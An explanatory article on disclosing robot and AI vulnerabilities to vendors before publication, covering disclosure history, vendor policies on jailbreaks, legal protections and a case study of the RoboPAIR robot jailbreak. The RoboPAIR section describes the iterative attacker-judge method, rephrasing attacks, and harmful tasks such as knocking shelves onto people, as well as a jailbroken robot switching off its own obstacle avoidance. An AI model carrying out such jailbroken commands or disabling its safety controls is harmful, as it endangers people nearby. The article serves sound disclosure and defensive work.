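# Disclosing Robot and AI Vulnerabilities to Vendors Before Publication

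## What disclosure before publication is, and why robots and AI models strain it

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling others about a security weakness in a product so that they can repair it or protect themselves. The product may be an operating system, a warehouse robot or the trained model behind a chatbot. Whoever discovers the weakness, called the finder, can tell no one, tell the vendor or tell everyone. The vendor is whoever can change the flawed product, such as a robot maker, an AI model's developer or a firm that combined a robot with a model. The decision is the finder's, even if the law may punish them for it afterwards. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, reminded other federal agencies in its *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* that anyone who holds such information can publish it at any time without warning them first.

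Some people defend keeping silent about a vulnerability, in the hope that attackers will not find it. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* points out that data on how this turns out are scarce, because the cases stay hidden. CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, is a coordinator, a third party that passes reports between finders and vendors. Full disclosure means publishing all details at once, whether or not a fix exists, typically with a proof of concept, which is working code or a demonstration that shows the flaw can be exploited. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Older texts call this "responsible disclosure", a name that fell out of favour after a decade of argument. The time between the first report and publication is the notice period.

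### The dispute over publishing flaws

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw told the vendor quietly. After CERT began work in 1988, many told CERT, which checked the report, alerted the vendor and published the flaw once a fix was ready. Schneier (2001) argued in *Full Disclosure* that vendors had no reason to hurry because nothing was published until they had a fix. Flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to talk about them. Frustrated researchers began posting full details to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq.

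Vendors complained that researchers published vulnerabilities without warning them. In June 2000, the pseudonymous researcher rain forest puppy (2000) responded with *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, a set of rules for notifying vendors that bound only its writer.

Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, put the vendors' objection most bluntly in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001). He wrote it after a year of damaging worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. Every worm on his list exploited a flaw for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code down to the file names. He argued that administrators did not need such instructions, because they can install a patch without knowing how the flaw is exploited, just as people take aspirin without knowing what causes a headache.

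The copied code is good evidence that publication made the worms easier to write, but weaker evidence for secrecy. Culp also reported that patches had existed before the worms struck, in some cases for as much as a year, but few people had installed them.

Schneier replied the next month that attackers sometimes know of a flaw long before the vendor does, and silence gives no protection against them. He added that vendors had dismissed vague reports as theoretical until somebody produced code, and that the same code let outsiders check that a patch worked. He proposed judging secrecy and publication by the "window of exposure", which is the area under a curve showing the danger from one flaw over time. The danger rises as news of the flaw spreads, jumps when someone writes an automatic attack tool, and falls after the patch, though never quite to zero. Secrecy is meant to keep the curve low,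 and publication is meant to bring it down sooner. Schneier thought experience had settled the matter in favour of publication, but he offered this as a practitioner's judgement and gave no measurements.

Culp and Schneier agreed on more than their language suggests. Culp wanted finders to work with the vendor and then announce what was affected and how to protect it. Schneier wanted the vendor to get a few weeks' notice. Both condemned handing out easy-to-use attack tools. They disagreed about whether the technical details should ever be published, and whether vendors would fix anything without the threat of publication.

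Christey and Wysopal (2002) tried to turn the common ground into a standard with *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, which they submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets technical rules for the internet. By "responsible" they meant only that the parties followed a formal, repeatable process. McWilliams (2002) reported that they withdrew the draft a month later, after reviewers objected that it did not deal with technical protocols.

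The word "responsible" stayed in use and took on a moral meaning. In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010), Google's security researchers complained that vendors were invoking "responsible" disclosure to delay repairs, sometimes for years, while attackers were finding the same flaws. Rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds a flaw that is still secret, is the main reason a long notice period carries its own risk. Google proposed a limit of 60 days for critical flaws in widely used software and later moved to 90 days, which has since become customary.

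Microsoft replaced the name "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" the same month. Katie Moussouris explained the change in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), quoting Chris Wysopal, co-author of the 2002 draft, who by then found "responsible" "too loaded". Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) conceded that the new policy was not a huge departure from the old one. The new policy added an exception that let finder and vendor warn the public before a patch existed if attackers were already using the flaw. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* gives the two names the same meaning, but the centre prefers "coordinated" because "responsible" turns a repair problem into an argument about who is good and who is bad.

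### A standard case, step by step

Suppose someone finds that a video-calling program lets a stranger read files on the user's computer. The finder looks up the vendor's published reporting policy and sends a description, an estimate of the harm and usually a proof of concept. If the vendor has no working address or does not answer, a coordinator can take the report instead.

The vendor should then acknowledge the report. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), issued with partners in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, gives two to three business days as an example of a reasonable time. The agencies also advise keeping such reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook or leak them. Next, engineers reproduce the attack on their own copy to confirm that the flaw is real, and rank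 it against everything else that is waiting.

Programmers then find the faulty code, rewrite it and test the result. Testing causes many of the disputes over timing. Moussouris explained that it is usually quick to check that a simple flaw is gone but slow to check that the update breaks nothing else, and that even a 1% failure rate could affect millions of Microsoft customers. It is good practice to let the finder test the fix too.

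The flaw also gets a CVE, a uniquely numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, which records its cause and likely severity. The vendor then publishes an advisory, ideally on the day the update comes out, that lists the affected versions and explains what users should do. Some vendors instead include the repair in a routine release without mentioning it. CISA and its partners discourage these "silent fixes", because far fewer owners install an update when they do not know why it matters.

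The last step is installing the fix. The table of duties in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* assigns this step only to the deployer, the person or firm running the product. This step failed in 2001, but automatic updates have since made it much easier on phones and laptops.

### Where the sequence breaks

A robot works in a warehouse, hospital or home that its maker does not control. Somebody there may have to take it out of service, load the new software and check that it still moves correctly. A reader commenting under Google's 2010 post mentioned critical equipment that needs recertification after every change. This safety check leaves the old flaw in place for longer. A robot that works beside people could plausibly face the same delay.

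*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) argues that robot makers take so little responsibility for security that the burden falls on users. Mayoral-Vilches works in robot security, an industry that stands to benefit from that conclusion, but at least one well-known case fits it. Hackaday described a flaw in a range of humanoid and four-legged robots from the Chinese maker Unitree. An attacker could take complete control of a robot, and a compromised robot could infect others within wireless range. With a flaw like this, an owner who never updates also endangers nearby robots. The people who found the flaw went public after trying to settle the matter privately.

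Robot vulnerabilities also differ in the harm they can cause. CERT/CC describes effects ranging from the exposure of a private email address to bodily injury, and robots are at the severe end of that range. Even Schneier made an exception for critical systems such as air traffic control, opposing the publication of flaws that nobody can easily fix and whose abuse would cause serious harm. A heavy mobile robot in a public building might meet both conditions. The risk of injury is a reason to be careful about what to publish, but also a reason not to wait long, because people standing next to the robot have a stronger claim to a warning than the owner of an email program that leaks data.

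A jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what it was trained to refuse, disrupts the sequence at an earlier step, the fix. A programmer can point to the lines in the video-calling program that let the stranger in, but a language model may have no such lines to correct. Its refusals come from training, in which the developer adjusts an enormous number of numerical weights until the model usually declines certain requests. The developer can respond to a jailbreak by training the model further or putting a filter in front of it. Either may stop the reported wording but let a variant through, and either may make the model refuse harmless requests. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning flaws often work only partly and are expensive or reduce performance, and recommended that disclosures put mitigations ahead of patches.

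Both sides of the 2001 quarrel relied on updates, so both arguments are weaker when a complete fix may not exist. Culp could tell administrators not to worry about how an attack worked because they had an update to install, and Schneier could defend publication because publicity made vendors write the update. Where there may be no complete fix, an owner given a vague warning can do little except limit what the model can do, and public pressure can get more effort from the developer but may not produce a cure. The contrast with software is imperfect, since some software flaws lie deep in a product's design and some makers abandon products they could repair. Developers of hosted models also have one advantage over robot makers, because they can change the model for every user at once.

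It is not settled whether a jailbreak belongs in the CVE catalogue. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) starts from the catalogue's definition of a vulnerability, a weakness whose exploitation harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Talking a chatbot into giving dangerous advice may harm none of these. The paper therefore proposes a wider term, "flaw", for unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design, and a disclosure process for such flaws. The Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) had already defined a vulnerability more broadly, as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a stated or implied security policy. Many jailbreaks meet that definition, whatever their mechanism. The question has some practical importance, though modest, because without a CVE an owner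 has no standard number to look up.

A jailbreak may also affect more than one firm's product, because attack wording that works on one model often works on others trained in similar ways. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report AI flaws, that firms do not by default pass on the reports they receive, so a finder who wants every affected developer to know must write to each of them. Telling more firms also increases the risk of a leak.

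An LLM-controlled robot, whose actions a large language model plans from spoken or written commands, combines these difficulties. It typically has at least two vendors. The model's developer can train the model to refuse more, but may not know that the model's output controls a robot. The robot's maker can limit its speed or the areas it can enter, but often can't alter the model. CERT/CC calls a firm that builds someone else's flawed component into its own product a "downstream vendor". In ordinary software, that firm can wait for the repaired component and ship it, but a robot's maker may never receive a repaired model. Longpre and colleagues add that developers need to know the exact model, its version and how the user accessed it. Someone testing a finished robot may be unable to see these details. RoboPAIR, a 2024 attack that jailbroke several LLM-controlled robots, presented its finders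 with this divided responsibility.

All of these cases involve what security researchers call a dual-use finding, a result that helps both a system's defenders and its attackers. For example, a hospital's delivery robot might obey anyone who claims to be a maintenance engineer. Publishing this flaw would let the hospital restrict who may speak to the robot, or switch it off until the maker responds, but it would also let a malicious visitor send the robot into a crowded corridor.

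Schneier accepted that most security tools have good and bad uses, and when in doubt he preferred to get the information to the people who needed it. He also recognized that attack tools are special because software separates skill from ability. Once one person has written the tool, anyone can use it. Christey and Wysopal observed that a finder can sometimes prove an ordinary software flaw by forcing the program into a faulty state, without building a working attack. But the text that demonstrates a jailbreak is usually the attack itself, and using it takes no more skill than pasting it.

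## Deciding whom to tell, and checking that it is safe to tell them

A jailbreak report usually contains the working attack, so the finder needs to send it to everyone who can reduce the harm and to few others.

For the hospital robot that obeys anyone claiming to be a maintenance engineer, there are up to four parties to tell: the model's developer, the robot's maker, the integrator, and the hospital. The integrator is the firm that connected the model to the robot, and it can change the model's standing instructions and decide whose commands the robot obeys. Sometimes the maker is also the integrator. The hospital, which operates the robot, can't repair it but can act fastest.

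The vendors need the text of the attack so they can reproduce it, but the hospital only needs to know that a stranger can redirect the robot and what to do until a fix arrives. The finder will rarely know which other hospitals own the same robot. Its maker is more likely to know, so the finder can use the report to ask the maker to warn them.

### Finding a channel

The finder then looks for where each vendor takes reports. Some vendors put a security.txt file on their website, a short file in a standard format that gives a security contact. Others use HackerOne or Bugcrowd, commercial platforms that handle reports for many firms. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, searched all of these, along with search engines and company websites, for 264 AI vendors and found no channel for 96 of them. They say they may have missed a few, but a finder who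 looked in the same places would probably miss them too.

The finder should read the channel's scope, which is the range of products and kinds of flaw it covers. One company may run several channels with different scopes. OpenAI takes reports of security flaws through a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports, but has a separate form for objectionable output. Google lists four kinds of prompt attack, accepts three of them in its AI bounty and sends complaints about content elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues, who compared 12 reporting systems, found that many AI researchers did not know which channels existed.

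A coordinator is useful when several vendors share a flaw or when a vendor doesn't reply. CERT/CC accepts reports about any firm's system. Its form has 13 compulsory fields, against four on OpenAI's bounty form, but the finder fills it in only once. Smaller coordinators include AHA!, which handled reports about Unitree's robots. Involving a coordinator means that one more party knows how the attack works, and the coordinator can't force a vendor to reply, so a finder dealing with a single responsive vendor has little reason to involve one.

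### What AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues drew their sample of 264 vendors from the product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, publishes in nine AI categories. Using these lists kept out firms that use the word "AI" mainly for marketing. They merged each company's products into one entry, and found that 168 of the vendors had a policy or at least a contact address. They sorted the policies' contents under 15 headings, such as scope and safe harbour, and then looked more closely at the 48 vendors that mentioned AI flaws. Two researchers separately coded 100 passages from those vendors' policies by theme and agreed closely, and one of them then coded the remaining 322.

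Piao and colleagues divided the vendors into three groups. The 46 "proactive" vendors told researchers how to report AI flaws, or at least which ones they wanted reported. Only nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and the model developer Anthropic, actively encouraged such reports and explained what they were looking for. Another 115 were "silent", with a channel for security flaws but no guidance on AI. The remaining 103 were "restrictive", a harsh label for most of them, because 96 had no channel for any kind of flaw. The other seven had a channel but did not accept AI reports through it.

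A vendor may still act on a report if its policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had such a policy and patched a flaw that let attackers run their own code through its assistant.

The policies that did mention AI accepted some flaws far more readily than others:

| Kind of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
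| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in text the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, so the percentages Piao and colleagues derive from them, such as 27% for jailbreaks, could shift a lot if a few vendors changed their minds. Still, it is fairly clear that vendors usually accept flaws that break a familiar security rule, for example by letting one customer read another's data, and are more reluctant to accept complaints about the content of a model's output.

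The study gives little evidence about robot makers. It defines AI vendors as companies that provide advanced models, generative applications or the infrastructure for training models.

### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding model behaviour. Eight wanted a demonstrable effect, and seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model. Five said it was not reliably reproducible, four considered the risk low, and two said they had no way to patch it.

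Google made a reasonable case for leaving out jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually "impacts a user's own session", so someone who gets a chatbot to write abuse is mainly exposing themselves to it. Google also doubted that anyone could prevent jailbreaks completely. OpenAI argued that model-safety problems do not suit a bounty because engineers can't fix them directly, one at a time. A vendor that paid for every variant of a jailbreak might keep paying without making its model much safer. Piao and colleagues' comparison with spell-checkers also favours the vendors, since nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting the spelling in abusive messages.

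The argument about a user's own session fails for a robot that works among other people. If a visitor redirects the hospital robot, patients in the corridor may get hurt. The argument about repair still holds, and a model developer could fairly add that it was the integrator who decided to put the model in charge of a heavy machine. That is a good reason to report the flaw to the integrator as well.

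Anthropic was more optimistic that attention would improve its models' safeguards, so it expanded its bounty to cover them. However, Longpre and colleagues describe this programme as open only to invited researchers.

A vendor that excludes a flaw from its bounty may still want to hear about it. Eight vendors, including OpenAI, take AI reports through a separate form or address, without paying for them. A finder who reads "out of scope" should look for such an address before giving up. It may also help to begin the report with the consequence. When both are true, "Anyone within earshot can take control of this robot" is closer to what vendors accept than "I found a jailbreak". That advice is partly a guess, since Piao and colleagues studied written policies, not how vendors handled actual reports.

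Piao and colleagues also want firms that build on someone else's model to forward relevant reports to the model's developer, or at least to disclose which model they use. Otherwise, a finder who has tested a finished robot may not know to tell the developer.

### Writing the report and delivering it

A good report lets a stranger repeat the attack and judge how much it matters. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people at 32 organisations, including developers, coordinators and researchers, about what such a report needs. Useful details include the exact model, how the finder accessed it, the steps to reproduce the attack, what the finder expected to happen, what happened instead, and who could be harmed. For a robot, the finder should add the hardware, its software version and the movements the robot made.

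A model can respond differently to the same input, so one successful attack is weak evidence. The report should give the attack success rate (successful attempts divided by all attempts) and the number of attempts. An engineer whose first try fails can then judge whether to keep trying. Reporting these figures also answers the complaint that people cannot reproduce such flaws.

The finder should say who else knows about the flaw and when they intend to publish. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that publication plans were critical for deciding which reports to handle first, yet only two of the 12 systems, CERT/CC's and Google's, included a question about them. The report should be dated, because the date starts the notice period and may start a legal reporting deadline for the vendor. Three vendors in the 264-vendor study also ask for suggested remedies. If a model has produced sexual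 images of children, the finder must not include them in the report, because possessing or sending them may itself be a crime, and should go to the authorities that handle such material.

Delivering the report can take longer than writing it when each vendor has its own form. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, to let a finder fill in one form and send the result to several recipients. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper led by Longpre, argued for better ways for outsiders to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. FLARE-AI follows that paper in defining flaws broadly, so a finder does not have to decide whether a jailbreak is a "vulnerability" before reporting it.

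The form opens with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the ordinary submission and directs the finder to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, but a finder can fill in up to 30.

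The finder can download the finished report and send it manually, or select recipients from a list of developers, coordinators and public databases of AI incidents. If the report names a model, FLARE-AI adds that model's developer to the list. Its design also lets developers receive the full technical details while incident databases receive only what is fit for the public. By default, FLARE-AI does not store reports, a sensible precaution because a central collection of unfixed vulnerabilities would attract thieves.

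The early evidence for FLARE-AI comes from security researchers who used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. They identified confusing terms and missing options, which the designers fixed. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether developers will receive more reports or repair flaws sooner. None of the organisations they consulted was primarily a robot maker, so someone who has jailbroken a robot should expect to contact its maker separately.

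### DJI's dispute with Kevin Finisterre

The vendor learns from a report who found the flaw and often how they found it. A vendor that dislikes the report can use this information against the finder.

On 28 August 2017, DJI, a Chinese maker of camera drones, announced a bug bounty for its software (DJI, 2017). Rewards ranged from $100 to $30,000, according to *Drone-Maker DJI Wants You to Find Its Weak Spots* (Meyer, 2017). Before going far into the work, the security researcher Kevin Finisterre asked whether the bounty covered the company's servers, according to Engadget's *DJI threatens legal action after researcher reports bug* (2017). He found he could reach data uploaded by DJI's customers. Techdirt's *Drone-Maker DJI Offers Bug Bounty Program, Then Threatens Bug-Finder With The CFAA* (2017) mentions photographs of passports and driving licences, and flight logs from accounts associated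 with government and military domains.

DJI offered Finisterre $30,000, according to sUAS News' *Don't mess with bug bounty hunters, DJI full infrastructure compromise* (2017), a piece written openly in his favour. They then disagreed over the contract, and The Next Web (2017) reported his complaint that the terms would limit what he could say about the flaw. He also received what he took to be a threat of charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. Techdirt reported that DJI's final offer gave him no protection against legal action. On 16 November he gave up the money and published his findings, along with his account of the negotiations.

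In a statement the same day, DJI called him a "hacker" who had refused its standard terms and threatened the company. Gizmodo Australia noted that DJI also posted more detailed bounty terms that day, nearly three months after announcing the bounty.

Nine days later, DJI gave a fuller account. It said it had closed the hole within a day of the report, and it denied threatening anyone or demanding silence. It also said that its last draft asked for 90 days of confidentiality, after which Finisterre could publish, and that he had agreed to this in principle and then broken off the talks. But DJI confirmed that it had sent him an unsigned draft letter about activities outside the programme that were "potentially in violation of applicable laws".

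Ninety days is an ordinary notice period, so if DJI described its last draft accurately, Finisterre had little to fear from that clause. The letter is harder to defend, because anyone who receives a letter about possible lawbreaking during a negotiation, even an unsigned one, will naturally read it as a threat. According to Techdirt, DJI also refused the one promise that would have removed the worry. But Finisterre had made himself easier to accuse by accessing customers' private files. A finder in his position should get written answers about scope, publication and legal protection before going further, and should stop as soon as the evidence proves the flaw.

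DJI reacted differently in 2018, when the security company Check Point reported a flaw involving user accounts. Fortune (2018) quoted a DJI vice president applauding Check Point's "responsible disclosure" and noted that Check Point had taken no reward. That may have left less to negotiate, though DJI had also had a year to learn from the earlier dispute.

### What US law and vendors' promises cover

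Finisterre would probably run less risk of prosecution in the United States today. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice directed its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) explained that prosecutors would also decline most cases that rested only on breaking a contract. Violating a website's terms of service should therefore not usually be enough for a criminal charge.

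The policy restrains federal prosecutors but not companies, and Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) warned that researchers might still face civil liability. The policy also may not cover all AI research, as Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026). The department had still not issued the further guidance that HackerOne had asked for. A jailbreak that gives a stranger control of a robot looks enough like a security flaw to fit the definition, but research into whether a chatbot gives biased answers may not.

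Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The US government considers exemptions every three years. In the latest round, which ended with the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024), the government refused to exempt research into the trustworthiness of AI systems.

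Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said of the refusal, in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), that the proposed research "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed this reasoning in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, because it meant that common techniques for red teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to test it, did not violate the section. That should reassure someone who only sends prompts to a model. Breaking a lock on a robot's own software carries more legal risk, because the existing exemptions for security research give only limited permission.

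Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their own platforms. A company can close a researcher's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that the implied threat of a ban discourages people from demonstrating safety flaws. A finder who loses an account may also be unable to check whether the developer's fix works.

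A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced standard safe-harbour wording for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and to take no legal action over it. They also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim.

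According to HackerOne's guidance, a vendor should not decide by itself what counts as good faith, or withdraw the protection afterwards. Good-faith security research must avoid harming people. That presumably rules out testing a robot in an occupied corridor.

Vendors have to opt in to the AI wording, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for conventional security research applies to new programmes by default. Adopting the AI wording does not widen a programme's scope, and it covers only AI systems that the vendor owns or controls. HackerOne has a commercial interest in these programmes, and its announcement did not name any company that had adopted the wording.

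Someone who finds a vulnerability in an LLM-controlled robot may need safe harbour promises from both the robot's maker and the model's developer, because one company's promise does not stop the other from acting. With only one promise in place, the maker could still sue or the developer could still close the finder's account, depending on which company had not made it.

One vendor's rules can also restrict what a finder tells another. Anthropic's policy, as CyberScoop describes it, supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to give notice before disclosing a flaw to any third party, which would include a robot's maker. In the first message to the developer, the finder should therefore name the other vendors they plan to inform and ask for any objection in writing. If a vendor won't promise anything, the finder can send the report through CERT/CC, whose form accepts anonymous submissions.

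## Sharing a robot jailbreak with vendors before publication: the RoboPAIR case

On 17 October 2024, the University of Pennsylvania's engineering school announced that its researchers had jailbroken a robot dog, a wheeled robot and a self-driving model. The school had informed the companies before it released the study, as Wojcik (2024) reported in *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots*. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, called their attack RoboPAIR and claimed the first successful jailbreak of a commercial robot already in use. They describe whom they warned in one sentence, and much of what they and the companies told each other is still unknown.

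### How RoboPAIR works

RoboPAIR adapts PAIR, an automated chatbot attack that three of the same researchers had helped develop. In PAIR, an attacker language model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge model scores the answer from one (harmless) to ten (a complete jailbreak). The attacker model then uses the answer and the score to write a better prompt. This process repeats until the score is high enough or the attack reaches its limit on rounds.

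PAIR did badly against robots. Its prompts tended to draw out information, such as a story or a tutorial, whereas someone attacking a robot wants it to move. When the target model did write code, the code often called functions the robot didn't have.

Robey and colleagues made two changes. They gave the attacker model a list of the robot's commands and some examples of harmful actions, and told the judge model to take any code into account. They also added a fourth model, the syntax checker, which scores the reply from one to ten on whether the robot could execute it. RoboPAIR stops when the judge's score and the syntax checker's score both reach a set threshold. In the experiments, the threshold was ten and the limit was ten rounds. If no prompt reached the threshold, the researchers used the highest-scoring one. Two human experts also checked every jailbreak.

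### The three systems and the results

Dolphins is a self-driving model from Nvidia whose weights anyone can download. It takes a short video of a road and a written request and produces a driving plan. The researchers counted a dangerous plan as a successful jailbreak, so no vehicle had to move.

The Jackal is a wheeled robot made by Clearpath Robotics and often used in academic research. The study's Jackal used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner. The researchers knew the planner's instructions and design, but the planner could not bypass the robot's lower-level controls.

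The Go2 is a robot dog that Unitree began selling in July 2023 for as little as $3,500, according to *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*, Robey's post about the study. Its assistant takes only voice commands and passes them to an OpenAI model, which the researchers believed was GPT-3.5. They prepared their prompts on a computer and read them to the robot through Unitree's phone app. They counted an attempt as successful only if the Go2 physically carried out the action.

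The researchers tested each system on seven harmful tasks. For Dolphins, these were driving offences such as running a red light or driving into pedestrians on a crossing. The Jackal and the Go2 shared a different list, which included blocking a fire exit, spying on people in a room, knocking warehouse shelves onto someone and finding a place to set off a bomb. The researchers tried each task five times with each method, for 35 attempts per method on each system.

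| System | Direct request | In-context rephrasing | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Dolphins | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal with GPT-4o | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2 | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

A direct request asks plainly for the harmful action. In-context rephrasing repeats a refused request but leaves out some of the details that made it harmful. The refused request stays in the conversation, so the model still has the information it would need to recognise the new request as harmful. The original PAIR, without the changes for robots, succeeded only 9 times on Dolphins, 5 on the Jackal and 17 on the Go2.

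These figures show that the three systems were easy to jailbreak, but they are less precise than they look. The researchers chose the tasks themselves, and five attempts at the same task are not five independent tests. Some of the movements were also mild. In the bomb-delivery task, for example, the Go2 walked a metre and sat down, which would have been harmful only if it had been carrying a bomb.

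That example also helps explain why rephrasing worked so well. Walking forward is harmless unless somebody is in the way, so a model can't judge the command from the wording alone. Developers can hardly train a robot to refuse to walk, as they can train a chatbot to refuse to give bomb-making instructions. Robey and colleagues concluded that LLM-controlled robots were "fundamentally unaligned", meaning that the robots could do harm even when nobody was trying to trick them.

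### Six questions about the disclosure

Anyone judging a disclosure needs to know whom the finders told, what they sent, how long they waited before publishing, how the vendors responded and what they fixed, and what the finders then released. For RoboPAIR, these answers are spread across several places, and some are missing.

Robey and colleagues told Nvidia, Clearpath and Unitree about the attack, along with "leading AI companies" that they did not name. OpenAI is the obvious candidate, since its models ran in both the Jackal and the Go2, but the researchers did not confirm this. They were right to contact both the robot makers and the model developers, but they did not mention warning any owners. They note that police and soldiers were using the Go2. These owners may well have learned of the attack from the news.

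The companies received the findings and a draft of the paper. If the draft resembled the published version, it contained the tasks, the success rates, the number of attempts and some working prompts, which are much more useful to engineers than a summary. It is not known whether the companies also received the code or the complete set of prompts, which would have let them test a fix against every attack in the study.

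The length of the notice period is unknown. The paper's reference list includes web pages that the researchers consulted as late as 18 September 2024, 29 days before Penn's announcement. If the companies received something close to the final text, they had about a month at most, well short of the customary 90 days. But the researchers could have sent an earlier draft long before that. Penn announced the work on the day of an event it was holding in Washington about responsible innovation, so the event may have influenced the date, though the timing could be a coincidence.

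Robey and colleagues thanked representatives of all three makers in their acknowledgements for "thoughtful dialogue" before publication, and said that it had strengthened the paper's arguments. They did not say whether the makers accepted the findings, disputed them or asked for more time. The makers' own view is also missing, as none of them replied when Choi asked for comment for *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Finders can't take a vendor's cooperation for granted. Unitree stopped replying to a different group of researchers in July 2025, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

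Neither the researchers nor Penn reported a fix. Wojcik wrote that Penn "is working with" the manufacturers to improve how they test and validate their safety protocols. That work may have been valuable, but it is not a fix, and Penn's announcement gave no date for any changes.

Some of the companies may have had little to repair. Nvidia could release a better version of Dolphins, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. Clearpath made the Jackal's body, but the planner appears to have been a research system added by someone else. Robey and colleagues also doubted that anyone would retrain the language models. They argued that the developer of a general model might not want to adjust it for one kind of robot, and that a robot maker might not have the equipment to do so.

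Unitree could probably have solved at least one problem alone. The researchers found that a jailbroken Go2 would switch off its own obstacle avoidance and then walk into whatever was in front of it. Unitree could have removed the language model's control over obstacle avoidance without changing the model itself. The public record does not show whether it did. Owners would have learned more from a sentence about this in the paper than from the general assurance that the companies had seen a draft.

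The paper includes an outline of the algorithm, examples of successful prompts for each system and a translation of the Go2's hidden instructions. But the researchers may never have released the code. Robey promised "soon-to-be open-sourced code" in a post on the day of publication, and the post still had the same wording in January 2026, 15 months later. No repository from the researchers themselves is easy to find.

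Some indirect evidence points the other way. Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran RoboPAIR and three other attacks in *RoboJailBench*, a set of standard tests for attacks on robots and self-driving systems, and described all four as coming from "publicly available, open-source frameworks". They may have found the original code or rebuilt RoboPAIR from the paper. They also released their own code and the attack prompts they generated, so a version of RoboPAIR is probably public now, whether or not the original researchers released theirs.

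### Their reasons for publishing

Robey and colleagues admitted that the case against publishing was perhaps stronger for robots than for chatbots, because their findings could help someone cause physical harm. They published anyway, partly because they did not expect this to lead to "imminent catastrophic risks". In their view, none of the three systems had the awareness or reasoning to carry out a harmful action without carefully chosen prompts and particular circumstances. An attacker would also need physical access to a Jackal or a Go2.

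They also thought researchers should look for weaknesses before companies succeed in building fully autonomous assistants. Finally, they argued that strong attacks lead to strong defences, as they believed had happened with image recognition and chatbots. Some of them later proposed a defence for robots in Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*.

The argument that the danger is limited sets a low standard, because disclosure rules also exist to prevent harm short of catastrophe. A robot that pushed a shelf onto a warehouse worker could kill them. The point about physical access is reasonable for a robot in a laboratory but weaker for one that works among strangers, although a passer-by would apparently still need the phone app to command a Go2.

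It also fits awkwardly with the rest of the paper, where the researchers call their findings a critical warning and stress that the Go2 is in use in war zones. Both can be true if the main danger comes from future robots, but an owner reading the paper in 2024 could reasonably have wondered whether to stop using the robot.

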